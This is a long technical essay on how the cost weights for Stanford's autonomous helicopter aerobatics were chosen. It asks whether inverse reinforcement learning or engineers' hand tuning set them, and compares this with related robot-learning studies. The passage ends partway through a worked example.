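Even with an exact model, an optimal pilot and unlimited recordings, several different rewards would still explain the flying. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes. A reward that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any recording. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which behaviour is optimal. Other rewards differ in substance but lead to the same optimal behaviour in the one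 environment where the expert was observed.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. The 2004 algorithm rules out the zero reward by searching for a reward under which the expert scores higher than the alternatives by a margin.

The harder cases are rewards that really differ but lead to the same best controller. For example, an off-diagonal entry in Q can penalize being too low while sinking. With short time steps, the total over a flight of height error times vertical speed error is half the change in squared height error between the start and the end. Every flight that starts with the same error and ends on target has the same total, however the pilot flies in between. An engineer could therefore add any multiple of this product to the cost without changing the best controller, as long as Q stays positive semidefinite, so no recording can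 determine its weight.

The same ambiguity arises in more general models, which often describe an imperfect expert as someone who chooses better actions more often, but not always. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that such an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary function of the state whose change from step to step can be added to the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the expert's choices depend only on how the actions available in a state compare with each other. A change that raises the long-run value of all of them equally therefore does not affect those choices. Researchers then pick one reward from the set by convention, which gives them no information about the expert.

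The ambiguity is narrower when the reward is a weighted sum of features. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the only changes to the weights that can't be identified are those that leave the optimal flyer's feature expectations unchanged, which are the flat directions of a matrix of second derivatives. The 24 helicopter features were all squares, which excludes the height-and-speed product above but doesn't guarantee that the recording determines every weight, especially for errors the pilot hardly ever made.

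The controls literature has found similar ambiguities in LQR itself. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) shows that if the system has a part that no command can influence, Q may not be unique even when the engineer already knows the other cost matrices. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (September 2026) finds that a continuum of indistinguishable objectives can also remain for controllers that re-plan at every step over a short horizon.

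How much this matters depends on how the weights are used. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) argues that any Q that gives the right gain is good enough for predicting an agent's behaviour. That is true as long as the machine stays the same.

Costs that give the same best controller on one vehicle can give different ones on another. Suppose a vehicle's speed *v* obeys d*v*/dt = *u* − *dv*, where *u* is the command and *d* is the drag. Over any run that starts and ends at the same speed, the total of *vu* − *dv*² is zero, so adding that expression to the cost doesn't change the best controller. On a vehicle with twice the drag, the total of *vu* equals the total of 2*dv*², so the added expression becomes a penalty on speed that the original expert did not have.

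Amin and Singh show that if the observer can choose the environment, each new one rules out rewards that the earlier ones allowed. An observer with complete freedom over the dynamics can identify the reward, up to scale and a constant, with a number of environments that grows only logarithmically. A psychologist can change a mouse's environment by rebuilding its maze. With a helicopter, the nearest equivalent would be to have the pilot fly the same manoeuvre on aircraft that differ in weight, rotors or control delay.

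## How were the weights chosen for the 2006 flips, rolls and funnels?

The team judged its controllers against its own pilot, and Stanford lists Benedict Tse as the pilot from November 2003 to November 2006. In the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues use one paragraph on the general procedure and a few sentences on the flip to explain how his flying influenced the weights.

### Keeping the comparison and dropping the calculation

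Abbeel and colleagues recorded a flight by the pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm on it, but the intermediate weights it produced were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter". They therefore set the weights by hand. They looked for the features on which the computer's flying differed most from the pilot's, raised or lowered the weights on those features, computed a new controller and compared again. They describe this as following the philosophy of the algorithm but not its strict formulation.

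The 2004 algorithm calculates a complete new set of weights in every round from the differences between the pilot's feature totals and those of the controllers it has tried. This can produce a negative weight on position error, which LQR can't use. The engineers instead started from weights that already worked and changed a few of them, so an error penalized in one round was still penalized in the next.

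A short argument shows why raising a weight moves a controller in the right direction. Write c for the list of cost weights and μ for a controller's feature totals, so that its cost is c·μ. Raise the weight on feature i by δ and recompute the controller. The old controller was the best one under the old weights, and the new controller is the best one under the new weights:

c·μ_old ≤ c·μ_new

c·μ_new + δμ_new,i ≤ c·μ_old + δμ_old,i

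Adding the two inequalities gives μ_new,i ≤ μ_old,i. For example, a heavier penalty on abrupt control changes can't make the controller more abrupt. This holds only in the model, and only for the feature whose weight changed. The totals for the other features can rise or fall.

It is unclear why unsafe intermediate weights were a problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tests its controllers in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and the designer only has to fly the one chosen at the end. The group later wrote that the danger lay in the early rounds, before the algorithm converges, which makes it harder to see why they didn't run it to the end and use the result. They may have wanted to compare the pilot's flights with the controllers' real flights instead of simulated ones, which would have required every round's weights to be safe enough to fly. Their account of the flip fits this explanation,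 but the final weights may also have been unsafe. The 2006 paper doesn't settle the question or explain whether the team discovered the danger in simulation or in the air.

### One hour and one correction

For the flip, the engineers set Q and R by hand, and in about an hour they had a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator. On the real helicopter that controller oscillated, which the pilot's flips did not, so they increased the penalty on changes in input from one time step to the next. Abbeel and colleagues report that this gave them their final controller.

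The pilot is not reported to have taken part in the hour of hand tuning. The engineers checked whether the simulated helicopter kept flipping, which tests stability rather than whether it flew like a person. The pilot played a part afterwards, through a single observation that anyone on the airfield could have made.

A more exact comparison would have been difficult for this manoeuvre. The team's sensors were much less accurate when the helicopter was upside down, so any totals measured during the pilot's flips would have been rough. The flip controller also used the two-phase design, in which the cost penalises departures from a planned sequence of commands. To score the pilot on that feature, the team would have had to compare the pilot's stick movements with a plan the pilot had never seen, and they don't describe doing this.

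We can apply the same steps to the small delayed system from earlier. Its first controller has weights of 10 on error and 1 on the command, which give the gain of 0.92 that looked best in the model. Its pilot weights error and effort equally and allows for the delay. The correction adds a penalty of 10 times the squared change in command. Each run starts with an error of 1.

| Flight | Total squared error | Total squared change in command |
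|---|---|---|
| Pilot, on the delayed machine | 2.17 | 0.55 |
| First controller, in the model | 1.01 | 1.55 |
| First controller, on the delayed machine | 8.55 | 6.86 |
| Corrected controller, on the delayed machine | 2.95 | 0.51 |

Compared with the simulated controller, the pilot has more error and less abrupt commands. The 2004 algorithm would turn those differences into cost weights of −1.16 on error and +1.00 on changes in command, and the negative weight makes this first set useless. In real flight, the controller does worse than the pilot on both measures, so the comparison doesn't suggest that the pilot prefers error. Real flight also exposes the delay that the simulator leaves out, and increasing one penalty then brings both totals close to the pilot's. This supports the team's approach, but the approach only works if the first controller can fly badly without being unsafe.

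The table also shows that picking the feature that "stands out" takes judgement. On the delayed machine, the first controller exceeds the pilot by 6.38 on error and 6.31 on changes in command, which is nearly a tie. But its error is about 4 times the pilot's and its changes in command about 12 times, and by that measure abrupt commands are clearly the bigger problem. The choice gets harder with 24 features measured in squared metres, squared radians and squared stick movements. Abbeel and Ng had scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 before comparing them. The 2006 paper gives no scale, so the engineers probably relied on their sense of what looked most wrong.

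### The rolls and funnels

The team reused the flip's cost matrices for the roll. Abbeel and colleagues report no separate comparison with the pilot's rolls and no further correction. The reuse is mild evidence that weights chosen for one manoeuvre can work for another, which is one of the attractions of learning a reward instead of a path. However, a roll is close to a flip about a different axis, and engineers had chosen these weights.

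The paper gives less detail about the funnels. The team reports several decisions about the form of the cost. A penalty on changes in input worked well without the two-phase design, and the funnels needed a cost on the running total of heading error. But the team does not report how it chose the weights, whether it started from the flip's matrices, or what it changed after comparing the helicopter with the pilot. The engineers had data for such a comparison because the pilot flew funnels to help them fit the dynamics model.

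Matching the pilot would have worked poorly for the funnels anyway. The helicopter's position error averaged 1.5 metres (root mean square) over twelve laps, and Abbeel and colleagues write that expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two laps at most. A pilot's total squared error over twelve laps would therefore be larger than the computer's. If the engineers had literally followed the rule of adjusting whatever differs most from the expert, they would have lowered the weight on position until the helicopter flew as loosely as a person. They evidently didn't do that. Where the pilot fell short, they must have used their own idea of a good funnel, one that passes through the same points on every lap.

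### In what sense did it converge?

After describing the hand-chosen weights, Abbeel and colleagues write, "The algorithm still converged in a small number of iterations." For the 2004 algorithm, convergence means that the pilot beats the controllers by no more than a set tolerance, and a theorem limits how many iterations this can take. Neither the definition nor the theorem applies to weights that engineers adjust by judgement. Abbeel and colleagues report no tolerance or final gap, and the theorem's proof depends on exactly how the algorithm picks its weights.

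The sentence most likely means that, after a few rounds, the engineers saw nothing left worth changing. That is a reasonable place to stop, but it depends on who is judging. The paper mentions one correction for the flip, so the "small number" may have been as low as two controllers.

Tuning the weights also didn't bring every maneuver up to the pilot's level. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues rated the 2006 funnels as expert-level but the flips and rolls as "novice-level" and significantly worse than their expert's. They blamed the hand-written target trajectories and the single dynamics model, not the weights, and they may well be right. But if the flips were still far from the pilot's when the tuning stopped, the engineers stopped because further changes to the weights weren't helping or because the flips were good enough, not because they matched the pilot's.

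### Inverse reinforcement learning or informed hand tuning?

The best argument for calling the procedure IRL is that it can be seen as gradient descent on a quantity that an IRL method could minimize. This quantity, the shortfall, is the pilot's cost under the current weights minus the cost of the best controller for those weights. In the model, it is zero when the pilot is optimal for the weights. Its slope with respect to any one weight is the pilot's total for that feature minus the controller's total, so raising the weight reduces the shortfall when the controller's total is larger. An engineer who always adjusts the feature with the biggest gap is therefore doing gradient descent by hand, one weight at a time, provided that one weight stays fixed to set the scale. On this view, the team kept the important part of IRL by letting the demonstration determine which way the weights move,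 and used judgement only to choose the step size.

The counterargument is that control engineers also tune LQR this way without any pilot. The only correction Abbeel and colleagues describe for the flip is a larger penalty on changes in input, and they had originally added that penalty for ordinary engineering reasons. Similar penalties are standard in the LQR literature, and an engineer would know to prevent shaking without seeing a demonstration.

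If the procedure inferred preferences, a pilot who tolerated more drift or moved the sticks more sharply would have led to different weights. For the flip as reported, any pilot whose flips didn't oscillate would have prompted the same kind of change. The pilot's style could have affected only the size of the increase, and the account doesn't connect that size to a measurement. For the roll, the pilot's style made no reported difference.

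The pilot supplied a recorded flight and a standard to compare against. The engineers chose the features, the starting weights and the size of every change, and decided which weights were too dangerous to try. They also decided when a difference from the pilot was a fault, as in the flip, and when it was an improvement, as in the funnel. "Informed hand tuning" better describes how they chose the weights for the flips and rolls. The general procedure is closer to IRL, because a team that followed it using measured feature totals would be inferring weights from behaviour, but the paper gives no such totals for any manoeuvre.

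### How the group described it

In the abstract of the 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues write that a pilot flew the helicopter "to help us find" a dynamics model and a cost function, which is true of both. In the method section they say openly that they chose the weights by hand. In the conclusion, they write that they used apprenticeship learning algorithms "to determine the reward function and to learn the model". This is accurate for the model but too strong for the cost function, because people chose the weights after setting the algorithm's output aside.

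The group continued to use the hand procedure as a guide for choosing weights after 2006. In the abstract for his talk *Reinforcement Learning, Apprenticeship Learning and Robotic Control* (2009), which drew on work with helicopters, a four-legged robot and autonomous driving, Ng wrote that some reward functions are so hard to specify by hand that a machine has to learn them. He didn't link this difficulty to a particular machine. The helicopter flew two manoeuvres with weights that took an hour of hand tuning and one reported correction. That hour doesn't include the engineers' work on the features and the two-phase design, and controllers without some of these had failed in flight.

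The group sometimes continued to say that the weights came from the pilot's demonstrations, but two later accounts leave that out. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues listed their apprenticeship learning contributions as learning a target trajectory and learning the dynamics, and treated the cost function as something the engineers choose. *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics* (Abbeel, 2011) lists the same two contributions in a talk outline.

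### What the team did not report

Several details that would help to settle how much the pilot's data contributed are missing from the 2006 paper:

- the values of Q and R, before or after the correction
- how much the engineers increased the penalty on changes in input
- the number of rounds of adjustment
- which manoeuvre the pilot was flying in the recorded flight
- the feature totals for the pilot and for any controller
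- the weights that the 2004 algorithm produced, including those it ended with, if the team ran it to the end
- any flight by a controller that used those weights

The last omission matters most, because without such a flight no one can compare the algorithm's weights with the engineers'. Outsiders can't easily make the comparison from the group's published flight logs, because the team recorded them in August 2008 with Garett Oku flying a Synergy N9, and the 2006 tuning used another pilot and another helicopter. The logs, which Abbeel and colleagues describe in their 2010 paper, contain the pilot's control positions and the helicopter's estimated motion during flips, loops, tic-tocs and chaos, so a researcher could still run an IRL algorithm on them and examine the resulting weights.

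## How much of the aerobatic performance came from the weights?

No one on the Stanford team reported an experiment that directly measures how much the weights contributed. Such an experiment would keep the helicopter, target trajectory, dynamics model and optimiser the same and compare flights with three sets of weights: one from the 2004 algorithm, one that an engineer tuned without any data from the pilot, and one from a rule of thumb such as Bryson's. The third set is needed because, if the first two performed equally well, that could mean either that both were good or that almost any sensible weights would do.

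The evidence is indirect. The Stanford group sometimes removed or changed one part of the controller and described what happened, and sometimes replaced several parts at once. Their reports suggest that bad weights could ruin a flight, but that most of the measured improvement came from the target trajectory, the dynamics model and replanning during flight.

### Choosing a feature and choosing its weight

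Leaving a feature out of the cost function is the same as giving it a weight of zero. So when Abbeel and colleagues describe what happened in 2006 without a certain feature, they are describing a test of its weight, but only at one extreme value.

Two of these tests showed large effects. Controllers without the penalty on changes in input were unstable in the air, and funnels without the integrated heading error drifted 20 to 40 degrees and often failed. With the heading term, the tail-in funnel had a root mean square heading error of 15 degrees over twelve laps. The group doesn't say how it measured the 20 to 40 degrees, so the two figures may not be comparable, but the heading term clearly helped because the controller stopped failing. Integral control seemed to matter less for the flips and rolls.

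IRL could not have found either feature, because the 2004 algorithm starts from a list of features and only works out their weights. If the engineers had left the four changes in input off the list, the algorithm would have adjusted the other 20 weights to bring the controller as close to the pilot as it could. At best, the engineers might have noticed from the remaining gap between controller and pilot that something was missing.

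The chaos manoeuvre adds a spin to a flip, and the spin made the dynamics too nonlinear for Abbeel and colleagues' usual method. They solved this by reformulating the model and the cost rather than by adjusting weights. The new cost ignored rotation about the vertical axis, so the optimiser controlled the tilt of the rotor while a separate setting controlled the spin.

There is less evidence about how large each weight had to be. The first flip controller's penalty on changes in input was too small, and the weight on integrated position error could be set too large, but the helicopter flew the roll with the flip's weights unchanged. Without the values, we can't tell whether the acceptable range for a typical weight was narrow or spanned a factor of a hundred.

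The small delayed system from earlier shows how a feature can matter a lot while its exact weight matters little. The model leaves out a one-step delay. The weight on error is 10 and the weight on the command is 1. The table shows results for different weights on the squared change in command, with the LQR controller recomputed for each. Each run starts with an error of 1.

| Weight on squared change in command | Total squared error on the delayed machine |
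|---|---|
| 0 | 8.55 |
| 1 | 4.66 |
| 3 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 2.95 |
| 30 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 4.33 |

Adding the penalty with a weight of 10 removes about two thirds of the error, but raising that weight to 30 or 100 changes the total by less than 10%. An engineer who included the feature and guessed its best weight to within a factor of three would do almost as well as one who found it exactly. The range of acceptable weights may have been narrower for the helicopter, since the first attempt, an hour of hand tuning in simulation, fell outside it.

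### Why an impossible target makes the weights important

The weights always affect how strongly the controller corrects errors. When the target trajectory is impossible to fly, they also determine which flyable path the helicopter takes instead.

Take a single command u and two penalties that are smallest at different values:

a(u − 1)² + b(u + 1)²

The best command is u = (a − b)/(a + b). If a is three times b, this gives 0.5. If b is three times a, it gives −0.5, so a change in the weights has reversed the direction of the command. Now suppose that both penalties are smallest at the same value:

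a(u − 1)² + b(u − 1)²

The best command is 1 for any positive a and b, so the weights are irrelevant.

Most real cases lie in between. If one penalty is smallest at 1 and the other at 1 − d, the best command is 1 − db/(a + b), so the effect of the weights is proportional to the gap d. Changing a/b from 3 to 1/3 moves the command by 1 when the gap is 2, but by only 0.05 when the gap is 0.1.

There was a large gap between the hand-written flip target and what the helicopter could fly, because the target kept it fixed in the air. Half a second without lift leaves the helicopter 1.2 metres lower and descending at almost 5 metres a second. The controller has to accept some error in height, speed or rotation, and the weights set how much of each. The group later called the choice of weights critical for targets like this one.

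The two-phase design for flips and rolls depended on the weights in the same way. DDP would generally have planned a different flip under a different cost, so by choosing the weights the engineers were in effect choosing the helicopter's path.

The funnels are a useful comparison because the same team flew them in the same year, also with hand-written targets. The engineers calculated the lean angle from the speed and radius, so the funnel's target accounted for the main forces on the helicopter. The group later rated the funnels as the better flown of the two.

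This fits the idea that a flyable target matters more than careful weighting, since the team describes correcting the weights against the pilot's flying only for the flip. The comparison is confounded, though, because a funnel is a steady motion, which a single dynamics model describes better than it does a flip, and because the team refitted the funnel model twice.

### "A fairly wide range of reward functions"

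Once the group began learning target trajectories from several of the pilot's demonstrations, the choice of weights mattered less. Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2010 that "a fairly wide range of reward functions" worked well, probably because the inferred trajectory was very close to one the helicopter could fly. They added that this had often not been the case with hand-written targets.

This is the group's most direct statement about how much the weights matter, and it is evidence against a large role for IRL. If the helicopter flies well with many different weights, an algorithm that finds especially good ones can't improve its flying much. But the statement is a remark in an overview of the method, with no reported experiment to support it. The paper doesn't report which weights the group tried, how much they differed, which manoeuvres the helicopter flew with them or what counted as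 working well.

Their explanation has more support. Two other observations in the 2010 paper suggest that the learned trajectories really were close to flyable:

- **Convergence.** DDP converged on the hand-written flips only when the team blended in the real dynamics gradually. With learned trajectories, this precaution hardly mattered for the usual airshows.
- **A single pass.** The trajectory-learning algorithm also learns corrections to the model, and under the corrected model the helicopter can in principle fly the learned path exactly. The group successfully flew a controller that came from a single backward LQR calculation, with no repeated optimisation.

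However, the new controllers also had more accurate models, and these, like the learned trajectories, could have widened the range of acceptable weights. In the small delayed system, the heaviest weight on error gave the best tracking when the model was right and the worst when the model left out the delay. A better model can therefore make previously dangerous weights safe.

Replanning during flight may also have helped, because a controller that recomputes its commands from the current state depends less on the orientation weights to keep the helicopter where the linear model is accurate.

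The finding has a consequence for IRL that the group doesn't discuss. If the target is exactly flyable and the cost penalises only departures from it, a pilot who flies it perfectly has zero cost under every set of weights, so the recording contains no information about which weights the pilot would choose. Only the pilot's mistakes and corrections provide that information, so the demonstrations that are most useful for learning a target trajectory are the least useful for learning the weights.

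Coates and colleagues list what the cost penalised for the airshow: errors relative to the learned trajectory, departures from the commands that go with it, and departures from the rate at which those commands change. They don't say how they weighted these terms. The group later explained that it had chosen the weights beforehand with the hand procedure of 2006, so the airshows also flew with hand-set weights.

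### What improved, and what else had changed

Coates and colleagues compared their new controllers with the 2006 ones on rolls and flips. They report that, during rolls, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position in the plane perpendicular to its axis of rotation fell from about 4.6 metres to about 2.3 metres. The new controller also used less collective control, a rough measure of the energy the manoeuvre takes. They report the same pattern for flips but give no figures.

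Unlike the 2006 controllers, the new system also had a learned target, a corrected dynamics model, replanning in flight and a faster command rate. Its cost function differed too, penalising departures from the commands in the learned trajectory, whereas the 2006 flips and rolls used commands that DDP had planned.

The weights may have changed too. The comparison therefore shows that the newer system was much better, but not how much each change contributed.

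The tic-toc is somewhat better evidence about the trajectory. Despite extensive efforts, the team repeatedly failed to fly it with hand-written targets, but the helicopter flew it on the first attempt with a learned target. Coates and colleagues explain that a feasible path is extremely difficult to write by hand because pitch, horizontal motion, vertical motion and thrust depend on each other in complicated ways. The failed attempts also used the 2006 version of DDP, so the target wasn't the only difference. But an hour of tuning and one correction had been enough for the flip. If the team adjusted the weights during the failed tic-toc attempts, which is likely but not reported, then no weights they found could make up for a bad target.

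By 2010, Abbeel and colleagues reported that they could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. The flip's weights alone had taken longer than that in 2006, so tuning the weights can no longer have been much of the work.

The autorotation landings are the group's best evidence of reliability. In an autorotation, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning during the descent, and the pilot then uses the rotor's stored energy to land softly. The controller made 25 of these landings without damaging the helicopter. No earlier controller had landed a helicopter this way, so there was nothing to compare it with, and the result is evidence for the whole system, not for any one part.

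The engineers also had good reasons to depart from the pilot's flying in the landings. For the final slowing-down phase, they took the pilot's best demonstration as the target and slowed it down so that it ended with no forward speed. Abbeel and colleagues explain that the pilot could judge height better than the computer, so he could safely keep extra forward speed and convert it into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer measured rotor speed better than the pilot and didn't need the extra forward speed. An algorithm that treated the pilot's speed as a preference would have copied it, even though it made sense only for someone who perceived height and rotor speed as he did.

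### Changes made one at a time

The clearest measurement concerns the dynamics model. During the first autonomous airshow, the helicopter's root mean square position error was 3.29 metres. After the group added data from autonomous flights to the model, the error fell 47%, to 1.75 metres.

The weights probably did not contribute to this drop. In Abbeel and colleagues' procedure, engineers choose the cost function once. If a flight is unsatisfactory, they refit the model and return to the optimisation step, which comes after the choice of cost. The team also kept the same target trajectory between flights, because relearning it would have taken several minutes, while updating the model and building a new controller took seconds. The paper gives only one pair of figures and doesn't describe the wind on either flight, but a drop of this size is unlikely to be due to weather alone.

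The model mattered so much because feedback can correct the model's errors only after the helicopter has started to move off its path, whatever the weights are. For the first 40 seconds of the airshow, the baseline model's predictions of vertical acceleration were off by about 1 to 2 g.

The group also tested how far ahead the controller should look. On a calm day, with winds below 5 miles an hour, they flew the second airshow repeatedly with horizons of two seconds, one second and zero. With a horizon of zero, the helicopter used the gains computed before take-off. It completed the airshow every time, but the total cost was significantly higher with the shorter horizons. These totals can be compared because the tests varied only the horizon and kept the same weights.

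Replanning made more difference in strong wind. In winds of about 20 miles an hour, the controller completed manoeuvres with replanning that were impossible without it. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far off its path that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back.

The horizon tests show that the group could change one setting and fly the same airshow again. They could have tested several sets of weights in the same way, but they don't report doing so. If a wide range of weights already worked, they had little reason to run those tests.

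### How "reward" came to mean a trajectory

In the 2004 algorithm and the 2006 paper, learning the reward meant finding weights for a known list of features. The group's use of the term then changed. In a short 2007 abstract, *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng wrote that IRL assumes a reward made of weighted features "rather than being defined by a trajectory". They described their own method as a different approach, which estimates the trajectory.

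The 2010 paper is less clear because it uses "reward function" both for something the algorithm learns and for something the engineers choose. It lists IRL only as related work, yet the title of its section on inferring the trajectory is about learning a reward function. Its overview then includes the instruction to "choose a reward function" after learning the trajectory. The algorithm learns the target trajectory, and the engineers choose how heavily to penalize each kind of departure from it.

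There is a mathematical argument for the title. Write s for the helicopter's state at some moment, s* for the target state and Q for the weights. Expanding the penalty gives

−(s − s*)ᵀQ(s − s*) = −sᵀQs + 2s*ᵀQs − s*ᵀQs*

The last term does not depend on how the helicopter flies. The middle term is a weighted sum of the state variables, and the weights come from s*. So if Q is fixed, learning the target trajectory is the same as learning a separate set of reward weights for every moment of the flight.

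But this is not what IRL does, because the trajectory algorithm never compares the pilot with other possible flyers. The 2004 algorithm was supposed to recover the trade-offs between different kinds of error. Those trade-offs are in Q, which the trajectory algorithm leaves the engineers to choose.

The algorithm gives one clue about the trade-offs, because it estimates how much the pilot's flights scatter around the hidden trajectory. If the pilot's height varies a lot between attempts while the orientation hardly varies, the pilot may care less about height. Coates and colleagues don't describe using these estimates to set the cost function. The estimates would also be hard to interpret, because they combine the pilot's errors with sensor errors, and a pilot may be inconsistent about something important because it is difficult.

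### Evidence for each component

"Strong" in the table means that the group changed that component alone and saw a clear effect in flight or in the optimiser.

| Component | Where it came from | Evidence of its effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the cost | Engineers | Controllers were unstable without the penalty on changes in input, and funnels often failed without integrated heading error | Strong, though with few figures |
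| Values of the weights | Engineers, with the pilot's flying as a standard | A larger penalty came just before the final flip controller; a fairly wide range worked with learned targets | Weak: no values and no comparison flights |
| Weights computed by the IRL algorithm | The pilot's recorded flight | No reported flight | None |
| Target trajectory | Pilot's demonstrations, plus hints from engineers | Tic-tocs flew first time after hand-written targets had failed; position spread in rolls fell from about 4.6 m to 2.3 m | Moderate: the model and the optimiser changed too |
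| Dynamics model | Flights by the pilot and the computer | Airshow position error fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m after refitting | Strong, though from one before-and-after comparison |
| Gradual change of model in DDP | Engineers | Optimisation of hand-written flips failed to converge without it; learned targets hardly needed it | Strong for hand-written flips |
| Replanning in flight | Optimiser | Longer horizons gave lower cost on a calm day; some manoeuvres in strong wind were impossible without it | Strong, though without published cost figures |

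## Does inferring weights from demonstrations do better than hand tuning on other machines?

The Stanford team never reported flying a helicopter on weights that an IRL algorithm had computed, but some of the same people used such weights to steer a car. Other researchers have since inferred cost functions for robot arms and small drones. They have mostly compared one inference method with another, so there is good evidence that inference can work but much less evidence that it beats hand tuning.

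### A car in a parking lot

*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) describes an algorithm that infers the weights for a robotic car's route planner from a few demonstrated drives. Such planners minimise a cost with many terms, some for where the vehicle goes and others for how smooth its path is. Engineers usually have to set the trade-offs between these terms carefully by hand, but demonstrating a few good drives is often much easier. The inferred weights reproduced different driving styles. The study's abstract reports no comparison with hand-tuned weights for the same car, so it supports inference as a way to save effort but doesn't show that it improves driving.

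The problem was probably easier on a car than on the helicopter for two reasons. A car can cross a parking lot along many drivable paths, and the weights determine which one it takes, so a driver who keeps to the lanes instead of cutting across empty spaces gives evidence about the weights. A helicopter pilot who closely follows a flyable target trajectory gives very little. Bad weights are also less dangerous on a car, because an engineer can look at the planned path before the car moves, and a stopped car stays where it is.

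### Scoring weights without computing a controller

The 2004 algorithm's most computationally demanding step is computing a new optimal controller in every round. Levine and Koltun avoid this step by checking whether small changes to the expert's recorded commands could have increased the reward under a given set of weights.

They assume that an expert is more likely to produce a flight the higher its total reward, with the probability rising exponentially. The exact probability depends on every other flight the expert could have made, which is too much to compute. They therefore approximate the reward near the recorded flight by a quadratic, and the log-probability of the recording becomes

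½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| + constant

Here g is the slope of the total reward as the commands change, and H is its curvature. If the recording is exactly at a peak, g is zero. Otherwise the first term is negative and counts against the weights. The second term is larger for steeper peaks.

The single command with two penalties, a(u − 1)² + b(u + 1)², illustrates this. If a pilot chooses u = 0.5, the slope of the reward there is a − 3b and the curvature is −2(a + b). For any fixed total of a and b, the formula is therefore largest when a = 3b, the ratio that makes 0.5 the best command. Finding this ratio does not require computing a controller. For an 80-second funnel, u becomes a list of 3,200 stick positions, but Levine and Koltun show that, with linearised dynamics, the computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the recording.

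The formula also deals with runaway weights. If the weights reward position error, the pilot's flight is a local minimum of the reward in at least one direction, because flying further away would score higher. Levine and Koltun start with an extra feature that makes every recording look like a local maximum, then gradually reduce its weight to zero. This method would rule out the weights from the earlier example, −3 on position error and 8 on abrupt commands.

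All of their tests were in simulation. They compared the method with two earlier inference algorithms on a navigation task and on a robot arm with up to eight joints. When the examples were good only locally, like a driver who takes every turn perfectly on an indirect route, the earlier algorithms did not converge to the right behaviour however many examples they had. In a driving simulator with human drivers, the learned "aggressive" style averaged 158.1 km/h, against the driver's 158.2. The learned "tailgater" style matched its driver less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3. They did not compare the learned driving costs with hand-tuned ones.

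The method still needs an accurate dynamics model, because it uses the model to work out how each command affects the rest of the flight. If the model leaves out a delay, the method could therefore still attribute the delay's effects to the demonstrator's preferences.

### Learning the cost on the robot

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) dealt with the missing model by using the real robot. They fit a rough starting controller to the demonstrations, ran it a few times, and adjusted the cost so that the demonstrations had a lower cost than those runs. They then fit a linear model to the latest runs and improved the controller with a modified LQR calculation that limits how far the controller can change in one round. They alternated the two updates, so the cost and the controller improved together.

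They tested this on a PR2, a research robot with arms, which had to place a plate gently in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. The baseline was relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that does not adapt its comparison runs as it learns. The last column of the table shows the results of optimising a new controller for the finished cost function.

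| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | Learned cost, new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the state | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The cost in the bottom row is the closest to the helicopter's. It is the squared length of a linear function of the state plus a fixed penalty on effort, so it belongs to the same quadratic family, although Finn and colleagues call it "affine". Inference could not make it work for pouring, because the robot has to keep the cup upright until it arrives and then tip it, and a single quadratic cost pulls towards the same state throughout. The helicopter's cost avoided this problem because it measured errors from a target that changed at every time step.

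For pouring, the gap between 84.7% and 34% means the robot learned the task better than the algorithm learned a reusable cost. Finn and colleagues say that the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the controller and discard the cost. That is sensible if the goal is only to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main advantage a reward was supposed to have over a recorded path.

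They also tried writing the cost function for the dish task by hand, but the arm moved too fast and too aggressively and cracked a plate during learning. This supports inferring the weights, since "gently" is difficult to express in terms of joint angles, but it was one attempt and not a measured baseline. It also shows that trial runs with a bad cost function can cause damage. On a helicopter, the limit on how far the controller can change would reduce that danger but not remove it.

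### Inferring weights from how the expert reacts

*A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on DDP, the optimiser that the helicopter group used. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights, computes the best trajectory for those weights, measures how far it is from the demonstration and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance.

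The adjustment requires knowing how the best trajectory would change if each weight changed slightly. Re-solving the problem once for every weight would be slow, and tracing the effect through every iteration of the optimiser takes too much memory. DDP's backward pass already computes how the best command responds to a change in state, so Cao and colleagues add the weights to the state as extra variables that stay constant during the flight. One more backward and forward pass then gives the trajectory's response to every weight, and the computing time grows in proportion to the length of the flight.

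Their main argument is that the usual "open-loop" measure of the mismatch, the squared distance between the recorded and planned trajectories, treats disturbances as if they had affected only the recording. But a pilot who is pushed off course corrects for it, so each disturbance also changes the commands that follow.

Cao and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the one-variable system used earlier, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), over two steps. The weights on the command and the final error are 1, and the weight on the earlier errors, θ, is unknown. Suppose the expert's true θ is 1 and the starting error is 1. The expert removes 0.6 of the error, leaving 0.4. A gust then adds 0.1, and the expert removes half of the resulting 0.5.

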